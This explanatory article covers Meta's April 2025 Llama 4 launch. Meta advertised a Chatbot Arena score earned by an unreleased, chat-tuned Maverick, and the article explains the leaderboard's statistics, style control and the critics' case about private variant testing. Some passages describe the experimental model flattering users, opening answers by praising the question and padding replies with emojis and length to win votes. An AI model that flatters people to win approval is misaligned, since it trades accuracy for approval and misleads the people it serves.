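# Meta's Llama 4 launch and the dispute over its leaderboard score

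## The April 2025 release and how Chatbot Arena ranks models

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two large language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised that Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Only one model ranked higher. But the score came from a different version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released.

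Two models were therefore called Maverick that weekend. Anyone could download the released Maverick (Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct), but visitors to Chatbot Arena had voted on the experimental Maverick (Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental).

### What Meta released and what it claimed

Scout and Maverick have open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and Meta published them so that anyone with strong enough hardware could run the models independently. Meta also previewed a third and much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training and which had served as a "teacher" for Maverick: Meta trained the smaller model partly to imitate the larger one's outputs. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch announcement, gives these sizes:

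| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts | Status on 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | released |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | released |
| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | previewed, still in training |

Total and active parameters differ because the models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a network holds many parallel blocks ("experts") and routes each token, a word or piece of a word, through only a few of them. Generating an answer therefore takes less computation, but all 400 billion of Maverick's parameters still have to fit in memory. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) relayed another developer's complaint that neither model would run on a consumer graphics card. Willison tried both through hosting companies and got junk output from Scout on one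 of them.

Most of Meta's boldest claims were about Maverick. The company said the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, and matched the newest version of DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding with fewer than half the active parameters. In the next sentence, Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited its Chatbot Arena score, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, used the same sentence in a launch post that Willison reproduced.

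Meta disclosed in half a sentence of its announcement that a special version of Maverick had earned the score, but did not explain there how that version differed from the one people could download. Elsewhere, Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. The disclosure was easy to miss. Willison first wrote that Maverick itself was in second place, then added a correction.

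Two models can share a name and the same initial training but behave quite differently because of post-training, which shapes how a model answers, reasons and follows instructions. Llama 4's initial training used more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Meta described three stages of post-training for Maverick: a light round of training on example answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts at harder prompts, and finally a light round of training on preferences between answers. Meta said the biggest challenge was balancing reasoning, conversation and the handling of both images and text. A developer who strikes that balance differently can get a chattier or drier model from the same initial training. The announcement gives no separate training recipe for the experimental Maverick.

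### Meta's position before the launch

Meta had been the leading maker of open-weight models. When it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it called the model "the first frontier-level open source AI model", and Willison (2024) judged it competitive with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks. The Chinese company DeepSeek then took the lead with two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on several benchmarks even an early version of Behemoth fell behind R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active ones. The comparison is a little unfair because Behemoth is not a reasoning model, but Meta had only a "coming soon" page for a reasoning model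 that weekend. The Verge wrote that DeepSeek's success had made expectations for Llama 4 especially high, and cited a report that Meta had repeatedly delayed the launch. Llama 4's second place on Chatbot Arena, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, made it look like a serious challenger to the best closed models.

### How votes become a score

LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. The project later became LMArena, which ran the site when Llama 4 came out. LMArena renamed itself Arena in January 2026.

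The basic procedure has hardly changed since *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the site. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor may continue the conversation with both, then votes that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. The names appear only after the vote. Votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Because models sometimes reveal their identity in their answers, the site also filters out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the site's statistics, describes this filter. Voters can still notice an answer's length and tone.

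Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores out of ten because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading standard. Later evidence supports this choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed over that time. People became harder to please, with the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

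The next step is to turn a heap of votes into one number per model. The obvious candidate is the share of votes a model wins, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out that this ignores the strength of the opponents. A mediocre model that met mostly weak ones would look excellent. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that $m$ beats a rival $m'$ at

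$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'})}}$$

Chatbot Arena estimates the strengths by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). To do this, it minimizes the sum of a penalty for each vote, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual winner. If the formula gives a model a 64% chance of winning, the penalty is about 0.45 if the model wins and 1.02 if it loses. A run of upsets therefore pulls two models' estimated strengths together. The calculation gives less weight to votes on pairs that the site showed often, so that a popular match-up does not dominate the result, and it counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

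The published Arena score is the same strength on a more familiar scale, with 400 points for every factor of ten in the odds. If one model's score is $d$ points above another's, its chance of winning a vote between them is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, since $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56 and $1/1.56$ is about 0.64. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a paper on a similar voting site for image and video generators, uses the same example with scores of 1200 and 1100. A gap of 400 points gives ten-to-one odds, or 91%. A gap of 10 points gives only 51.4%, yet it can span several places in a crowded part of the table.

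The formula uses only the differences between scores. If LMArena added 500 points to every model, no prediction would change, so a score of 1417 is meaningful only relative to the other scores at the time. The formula also lets the site compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and has a 76% chance of beating it. But voters might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which a single list of scores cannot represent.

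Meta's term "ELO" comes from a rating method that Chatbot Arena no longer uses. The site began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for a fixed model. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration in which processing the same matches in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. LMSYS's December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), announced the switch to Bradley-Terry, in which the order of the votes makes no difference.

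The switch came with an assumption that matters for Llama 4, which is that each name on the list refers to one unchanging model. LMSYS therefore stopped pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which by the formula means voters would choose the March version 57% of the time. LMSYS was cautious about explaining the gap, because the crowd's prompts might have changed between the two periods and the March version had not faced the newer models. It put the March version back on the site, and after about 1,000 new votes that version was still doing well. LMSYS had thus published evidence, sixteen months before Llama 4, that two versions under one product name could get quite different scores.

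Every score also has a margin of error. As of January 2024 the average model had about 8,000 votes, which gives a margin of roughly 8 points either way if its opponents are evenly matched and have known scores. Chiang and colleagues accounted for this by defining a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own, so two models with overlapping margins can share a rank even if their scores differ. A new model has fewer votes and a wider margin. Under the site's rules as of April 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before its score is posted.

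LMSYS's policy of 31 May 2024 also let developers test unreleased models on the site, but reserved the public leaderboard for models that outsiders could use through open weights, an API or a public service. An unreleased model, called a private variant, appears in the blind votes under an anonymous label. Once its score has settled, the site shows the result only to the developer and removes the model. By April 2025, the site had evaluated more than 400 models and run more than 300 pre-release evaluations, according to LMArena's *Two year celebration* (2025).

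### Why the ranking carried weight

Chatbot Arena owed much of its reputation to the weaknesses of other benchmarks. Most benchmarks use a test set, a fixed list of questions, usually with known answers. The scores are meaningful only if the model did not see the questions in training. Test questions or answers can get into the training data, deliberately or by accident, which researchers call contamination. This easily happens by accident because developers train their models on much of the public internet, where the questions often appear. Within days of Llama 4's launch, a rumour spread that Meta had deliberately trained the model on test sets, which Meta denied. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new prompts every day, so a developer cannot simply train on the answers. These prompts are also closer to what people use chatbots for than multiple-choice questions are.

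Singh and colleagues, who are among the leaderboard's harshest critics, call it the de facto standard for comparing models and say it has enormous influence on the press and the industry. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in how it operates, but they have no obvious reason to flatter it on this point. They also describe close competition among the big developers for first place. A Google model took it on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Google model a day later. On 4 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top.

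Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* called performance on Chatbot Arena not particularly meaningful, because voters can judge answers in completely different ways. Chiang and colleagues had found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which answers part of this objection. Their finding means the votes are more than noise, but it leaves open whether the qualities that win a quick comparison are the ones a developer needs in a product. Willison offered a more resigned defence of Chatbot Arena, telling The Verge it was the "most widely respected general benchmark because all of the other ones suck".

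Developers who want to build on an open-weight model have dozens to choose from and little time to test them, so a public ranking is a natural place to start. Meta was giving the weights away and wanted developers to adopt them, which made a high rank valuable. Willison told The Verge that Maverick's second place had been impressive and that he regretted not reading the small print.

### The first week

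- 5 April: Meta released Scout and Maverick, previewed Behemoth and advertised the score of 1417.
- 5 April: Willison noted Maverick in second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro; the entry was the experimental Maverick.
- By 7 April: AI researchers noticed in Meta's documentation that the model on the leaderboard differed from the download, and the news site TechCrunch was the first to report it.
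- 7 April: Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets and attributed uneven quality to implementations that still needed stabilising.
- 7 April: The Verge added a statement from Meta, which described the experimental Maverick as "a chat optimized version we experimented with".
- 7 April (8 April by the date on Willison's blog): LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles, said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and announced a change to its policies.
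- 9 April: The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) carried an update saying that LMArena still planned to test the released Maverick.
- 11 April: A user on X pointed out the released Maverick in 32nd place, in a post that Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduced.

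## How Meta, its critics and the leaderboard's operator explain the episode

Nobody disputes that Meta advertised the score of one model and released a different one. The dispute is over whether Meta disclosed this clearly enough, and how much the leaderboard's own rules were to blame. Meta, outside critics and LMArena gave their answers within days of the launch. Singh and colleagues added a fourth at the end of April in their study of Chatbot Arena.

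### Meta's defence

A Meta spokesperson addressed the leaderboard score in an email to The Verge, and Al-Dahle responded to complaints about quality in a post on X. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, returned to the subject on a podcast about three weeks later.

Meta's best defence of the score is that it disclosed the difference. The takeaways at the top of its announcement included the phrase "experimental chat version", and the model's name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". Even Heise, whose headline accused Meta of cheating, accepted that the name was correct and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions.

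Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". On this view, the experimental Maverick was a product of ordinary development. Singh and colleagues, who criticise Meta's conduct, partly agree. They write that a developer typically finishes with several candidate versions, each better at different tasks, and must choose between them. Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version and would see how developers customised it. Read generously, this means that open weights are a starting point from which a developer could make a chattier Maverick.

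Zuckerberg was blunter in a passage from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that Willison (2025) posted on 1 May. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He offered this as a reason to distrust the leaderboard. He added that its voters' uses often differ from what a normal person does with Meta's products, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which he called a great model, was not near the top. Meta, he said, would be guided mainly by what the users of its own products value. This position is coherent but somewhat at odds with the launch, where Meta listed the score among the takeaways. It also differs a little from Gabriel's, since "also performs well" suggests that the leaderboard result was a welcome side effect of tuning for chat.

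Al-Dahle's post of 7 April, which VentureBeat published, responded to two other charges: that the models performed worse in use than Meta's benchmark results suggested, and the rumour about test sets, which began with an unverified post attributed to a Meta researcher. The charges reinforce each other, because a model trained on the test questions will score well on the test and do worse in ordinary use. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that disappointing results, particularly on various cloud services, had fuelled the rumour.

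Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained the models on test sets ("that's simply not true and we would never do that"). He attributed the disappointing results to the hosting companies' implementations, which he said would take several days to get right because Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready". He said Meta would keep fixing bugs in the meantime.

The explanation is plausible on its face. When a developer publishes weights, each hosting company runs them with its own software, which must reproduce the model's design exactly. Llama 4 was Meta's first family of mixture-of-experts models, so the software had to send every token to the right expert. Meta had also changed how the models track word positions so that Scout could take in very long texts. A small mistake in implementing either feature can produce bad answers even when the weights are good.

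The junk output Willison got from Scout looks like a case of this. The model repeated the same two words until it reached its output limit. Willison suspected that the service had routed him to a broken copy. When he later sent the prompt directly to Groq, one of the hosting companies, Scout followed his instructions, but its answer was very short.

Al-Dahle did not mention Chatbot Arena in the post. Meta had made the experimental and released Mavericks as separate versions, so faulty hosting could not explain why they differed.

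### The critics' complaint

Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me", because he could not use the model that had earned it. Developers choosing a model want a benchmark to predict how that model will behave once they install it. The score of 1417 predicted how the experimental Maverick would do against its rivals, but nobody outside Meta could install that version. This practical objection does not depend on what Meta intended, what LMArena's rules allowed, or how clearly Meta labeled the model as experimental.

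Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who used to work at Meta, was angrier. In *Llama 4* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he called the move "sneaky" and the advertised results "fake". He also objected that Meta had based its major marketing push on a model it then withheld from the people who had built on earlier Llama models, which he called "a major slight" to the community.

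Lambert also had a technical concern, because he had seen many open models whose makers tuned them to maximize their Chatbot Arena scores, which weakened important skills such as mathematics and coding. If such tuning usually has this effect, a high score from a specially tuned version may point developers to a model that is weaker at serious work.

Lambert thought Meta had cheated its own community, but he also thought it had advertised the less impressive of its two Mavericks. He found the released version "quite smart", with a reasonable tone, and the experimental one "juvenile". In his view, the experimental version was hurting Llama 4's technical reputation because it was chatty and off-putting, and was the easiest one for people to find and talk to.

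Lambert's essay also bears on Al-Dahle's explanation of uneven quality. Many people had noticed that Llama 4 behaved very differently on Chatbot Arena and on other services, even when they used the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that Meta recommended. Lambert pointed out that Chatbot Arena had a different model, which was a simpler explanation than faults in the services. He did not reject Al-Dahle's explanation altogether, and suspected that hosting problems had caused the strangest independent test results.

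Meta also argues that it had disclosed all this. The critics reply that a note has to be about as easy to see as the claim it qualifies. Even Willison had missed the phrase, and Lambert had to direct his readers to the fine print at the bottom of Meta's chart of the score.

Readers who noticed the phrase still had to work out what it implied. Heise complained that Meta nowhere stated that the result did not belong to the freely available model. A regular visitor to the leaderboard could not have concluded this from the word "experimental" alone, because Google had taken first place in November 2024 with a model labelled "Exp 1114", and the site's policy reserved the public ranking for models that outsiders could use. A visitor who knew the policy had some reason to assume that this version of Maverick was available too.

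### LMArena's position

LMArena mildly faulted Meta. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena referred to "confusion" but did not accuse Meta of lying or breaking a rule. It promised to update its policies to prevent a recurrence and said it would add the released Maverick to the site.

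Meta had called the model "chat optimized", which describes a kind of product. LMArena described it as optimized for human preference, which is what Chatbot Arena measures, and so came closer to saying that Meta had tuned the model for the test.

LMArena has never treated private testing itself as the problem. When Singh and colleagues criticised the practice, it replied that Meta was one of many developers it had helped to test models before release, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. There is a good argument for such testing. A developer with several candidate versions needs to know which one people prefer, and Chatbot Arena lets it ask thousands of them before choosing which to release. The Decoder quoted LMArena as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive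 thing". On this view, a developer who tunes a model to please voters is not cheating, because pleasing people is much of what a chatbot is for.

LMArena also denied favouring some developers. In a reply on its site, it said that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said that large companies submit more because they develop more, and that since the start of 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. LMArena also argued that the advantage a developer gains by picking its luckiest variant soon disappears, because the site keeps collecting votes after the release and the new votes correct a score that began too high.

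This last argument depends on the model on the leaderboard being the one that people can use. LMArena said in the same reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet the experimental Maverick had entered the public ranking. LMArena attributed this to Meta misreading its policy, but in its April statement it did not say which clause Meta had misread or how the entry had got past LMArena's own staff.

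### The case against the leaderboard's rules

Singh and colleagues put much more of the blame on the rules. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A high place on Chatbot Arena had become well worth targeting. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025), who had respected Chatbot Arena more than almost any other leaderboard, noted that in 2025 a high place was worth real money, especially from investors.

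Singh and colleagues argue that LMArena let some developers test many variants at once, see each score in private and choose which model to make public. They say this rewards luck as well as merit, since the best of many noisy scores will probably be too high. The developer also collects the prompts that visitors type, which it can use to tune its next version. A rival that submits one model and accepts the result may rank lower even if its models are better on average, so a company gains nothing by holding back. They add that the rules did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard would match the one offered to the public, and they give the Llama 4 launch as their example.

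Singh and colleagues found the most private variants from Meta, which tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4, but they think the practice was older and more widespread. They note that Google took first place twice in one week in November 2024, which they argue is unlikely unless a company is testing several versions in parallel. They acknowledge that they could identify private variants only from data they collected between January and March 2025. Because Meta was preparing its launch during that period, they may have undercounted variants from companies that had less to launch. In their abstract for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they no longer name Meta and refer only to "one provider".

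The argument began when Cohere noticed that LMArena's site seemed to show Aya Expanse, an open-weight model the company had submitted, less often than closed models. When its researchers asked LMArena about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. LMArena's answer that the policy was public and open to everyone therefore directly contradicts their account.

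Singh and colleagues blame the companies as well as the rules, and call the labs' apparently wilful gaming of the scores "a new low for the AI research field". They are less critical of LMArena. They think its problems may have built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large developers, as a small academic project became important.

They recommend five changes:

- publish the score of every variant tested, permanently, with no option to withdraw it;
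- set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time for each developer;
- retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models;
- choose which models to show according to where the ranking is most uncertain;
- list every model that the site has retired.

None of these five would require a developer to release the model that earned its advertised score. They deal with how developers choose among their scores, whereas Willison and Lambert had objected in April to the use of a model other than the one Meta released.

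In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's assurance that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. This disappointed him because a developer can test dozens of variants privately and then release the one with the highest score. He wrote that the arrangement was "very actively incentivizing models to game the system". He wanted a footnote on any model in first place, giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores, so that he could tell whether the developer had mainly gamed the benchmark or had built a family of models that all scored well.

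### Where the accounts conflict

These explanations are largely compatible. Meta may have labelled the model correctly and still left most readers with the wrong idea, which is roughly what LMArena said. Faulty hosting may also have spoiled some people's first impression of Llama 4, as Lambert allowed, whatever the merits of the score. Gabriel describes as ordinary experimentation largely the same behaviour that Singh and colleagues condemn as common practice, and Zuckerberg's view that many benchmarks are "quite easily gameable" is close to theirs. LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree most sharply, over whether private testing distorts the ranking and whether every developer had the same access to it.

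Several disagreements turn on facts:

- How differently did the two Mavericks behave? Heise thought it unclear how much difference the modification made, and Meta's label matters less the larger the difference was.
- Did Meta build the experimental Maverick to do well on Chatbot Arena, or did a model tuned for chat happen to do well there?
- How far does choosing the best of many private variants raise a score, and for how long? LMArena says the effect is minimal and fades, while Singh and colleagues say it can put a weaker family of models above a stronger one.
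- Did all developers know that they could test many variants? LMArena points to its published policy. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab doing so and concluded that only certain developers had been told.
- Did test questions or answers get into Llama 4's training data? Al-Dahle denied deliberate training on them, which does not exclude accidental contamination.
- Did unfinished hosting software cause the poor results that people reported, or were the released models weaker than Meta's figures suggested?

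## Did the leaderboard score misrepresent the model people could download?

Yes, the score misrepresented the downloadable model to anyone who used it to judge that model. The experimental Maverick wrote very different answers from the released one, and voters liked them much better. But people who said Meta had cheated could mean that it falsified data, misled readers or broke a rule, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others. The votes appear to have been real. Meta's wording was likely to mislead people and did mislead at least one careful reader. The rule that most clearly applied was LMArena's rule about its own leaderboard.

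### How the two versions answered

LMArena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's head-to-head battles. The Decoder reported that the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. A reader of the newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new AI models, complained that it was hard to find an answer that did not open by praising the question, and that simple questions often got replies of 1,000 words or more. Mowshowitz wrote in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* that answers people had voted for seemed "absurdly obnoxious and bad".

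When asked "what time is it?", the experimental Maverick produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis, according to Surge AI, although a model without a clock needs only one sentence to say that it doesn't know. Surge AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in criticising free crowd votes. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* describes another example, in which the model used family reunions to explain queries, keys and values, the quantities a language model uses to decide which earlier words matter to the current one.

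These impressions come from people who disliked what they read and picked their own examples. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions of Maverick more systematically in *Feedback Forensics*. They could no longer use the experimental version, so they took its answers from the published battles and gave the same prompts to the released version. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which answer in each pair was longer, more formal, more enthusiastic and so on.

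Their measure, called strength, multiplies two numbers. One is the share $r$ of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other for a trait. The other is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. If the judge picked the experimental Maverick in a fraction $p$ of those pairs, kappa is $2p-1$, so

$$\text{strength} = r(2p-1)$$

This is the share of all pairs in which the experimental Maverick showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the released one did. It runs from −1 to 1.

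| Trait | Strength for the experimental Maverick |
|---|---|
| Longer | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the judge found the experimental Maverick's answer longer in 97 or 98 of every 100 pairs. Strength measures how consistently two models differ, not by how much, so the table doesn't show whether the answers were twice as long or ten times as long. Findeis and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with several Claude models and later OpenAI models, on a different set of prompts, and none of those pairs differed in length as consistently as the two Mavericks did. The largest strength for length in those comparisons was 0.85, in either direction.

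Meta's modification changed the style of the model's answers very substantially, although Heise had thought the size of its effect unclear. Its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, which reviewed the battles, calls it baffling that people kept choosing answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose", but gives no error count.

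The same toolkit gives a clue about what Meta had tuned the model for. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, the kappa score implies that voters chose the better-structured answer about 62% of the time when the two differed in structure. The figure is about 58% for length and for enthusiasm. Two of the experimental Maverick's most pronounced traits, engaging with the user and using personal pronouns, made almost no difference to those voters' choices. They mattered much more in MultiPref, a separate dataset of expert and non-expert judgements, where people preferred the more engaging answer about 70% of the time.

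So the experimental Maverick doesn't look like a model built purely from Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes. It might have come from more general training on what people like. Mowshowitz allowed for this, writing that Meta had optimised either for the leaderboard itself or for a similar ranking used in training. But voters' tastes may have shifted by 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg's later remark that his team could easily tune a version of Maverick to reach the top suggests that Meta had the leaderboard in mind.

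### What the retest found

After LMArena added the released version of Maverick, it ranked 32nd. Tech Edition noted that this was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from the end of April, gave its rank as down to 35th.

Chance cannot easily explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd. A new entry has few votes, so its score has a wide margin of error. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so 8 points either way at 8,000 votes implies about 16 at 2,000. But Chatbot Arena's ranks already allow for these margins. An official rank of 32nd therefore means that 31 models were clearly ahead, while only one had been clearly ahead of the experimental Maverick.

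Al-Dahle blamed faulty hosting for the poor results people were getting elsewhere, and this could in principle also have lowered the released version's score in its first week. If hosting had been the main cause, the model would probably have climbed the leaderboard as the hosting companies fixed their software. It had not climbed by the end of the month, although its rank also depended on which new rivals had arrived.

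The thirty-place gap between the experimental and released versions of Maverick may not reflect a large difference in quality. Win rates depend on the difference in points, which the ranks don't show. By the formula for Arena scores, a gap of 100 points would mean that voters choose the experimental version 64% of the time, and a gap of 150 points would mean 70%. The middle of the leaderboard was crowded, and The Decoder cautioned that the differences in score were often marginal. It also noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used and liked. A low rank on Chatbot Arena is weak evidence that a model is bad at the work a developer needs.

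It is still strong evidence about the advertisement, because Meta had cited the score as a measure of Maverick's performance, and the Maverick people could download ranked far below second on that same measure.

### How much of the score was style

LMArena already had a tool for separating what a model says from how it says it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, an adjustment that estimates how much voters reward length and formatting and then removes that part from each model's score. The method adds extra terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

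$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'}+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

As before, $\xi_m$ is the strength of model $m$. The four $z$ terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each $\gamma$ is the weight voters gave the corresponding feature. The calculation estimates the strengths and the $\gamma$ values together from the same votes. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the formula attributes those wins to length and gives the model a lower strength.

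LMSYS measures differences proportionally. For length, it divides the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum, so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33 and 520 against 500 gives 0.02. It then rescales each feature so that the $\gamma$ values are comparable.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a $\gamma$ of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, an advantage of one unit in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, as much as a 43-point lead would. The same advantage in bold text is worth about 3 points. These figures depend on which features are in the formula. When LMSYS left length out, the $\gamma$ for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers also tend to have more lists.

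The adjustment could move a model a long way. When LMSYS first applied it, in August 2024, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The experimental Maverick fell only from 2nd to 5th, with an adjusted score of 1307. (It would be a mistake to subtract this from 1417 and conclude that style was worth 110 points. The adjustment shifts every model's score, and only differences within one list mean anything.)

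This result is slightly puzzling, because if length and formatting fully explained the experimental Maverick's advantage, adjusting for them should have brought its score much closer to the released version's. One possible reason is that its tuning also improved something voters had good reason to value, such as the thoroughness of its explanations. Another is that the adjustment misses a lot. It uses one average value for each feature, whatever the model or prompt, and the 2024 version had no term for emojis, flattery or enthusiasm.

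LMArena soon began adjusting for some of these. Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a version that also counts emojis and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each answer's tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Under this adjustment, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank, and the drier Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except the mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked the model to insult them.

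The 64% is a raw win rate, so some of it may reflect cheerful models also being better models. Arena acknowledges that style and quality are hard to separate, as LMSYS did in 2024. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, so a formula that penalises length will remove some credit the answer deserved. Separating the two properly would require an experiment that varied the style and held the content fixed.

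*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a later study of the French leaderboard Compar:IA, analysed how vocabulary, sentence structure, length and formatting were associated with about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. Many of these associations overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each feature contributes. Adjusting only for length and formatting also leaves out vocabulary and sentence structure. The experimental Maverick's fifth place under style control therefore isn't its "true" rank. Style control shows that its presentation helped it, probably by more than three places, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

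### Whether the votes were genuine

Lambert called the advertised results "fake", which fits his anger at Meta for withholding the model, but the evidence does not support the charge if taken literally. LMArena computed the score of 1417 from votes that people cast without seeing the models' names, and Meta reported it correctly. People who read through the battles were appalled by the voters' taste, but they accepted that voters had preferred these answers.

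Later analysis suggests that voters' preference for the experimental Maverick was robust. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) computed a new Bradley-Terry ranking from Chatbot Arena votes, and the model still came seventh in a field that included models from May and July 2025. The paper also divided the votes into categories with separate rankings, to account for people's different preferences. The experimental Maverick came first or second in at least five of these categories, which together had about 15% of the estimated weight. Many people seem to like a chatty, enthusiastic model, even though reviewers found it tiresome.

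An insider could probably have recognised the experimental Maverick by its style despite its anonymous label, so Meta could conceivably have planted votes. LMArena's policy provides for identifying anomalous users, and in its statement on Llama 4 LMArena faulted Meta for poor labelling but did not mention suspicious votes. Mowshowitz distinguished optimising a version to do well on Chatbot Arena from "actual outright cheating". He opened a prediction market on whether Meta had gone beyond optimisation, and expected that nobody would ever know for sure.

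### What Meta told its readers

Meta's defence is that it disclosed the difference. The relevant passage ends a bullet point about Maverick in Meta's announcement. After comparing Maverick with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, Meta wrote that "Llama 4 Maverick offers a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and then gave the score of "an experimental chat version". Two bullet points later, it invited readers to download Scout and Maverick that day.

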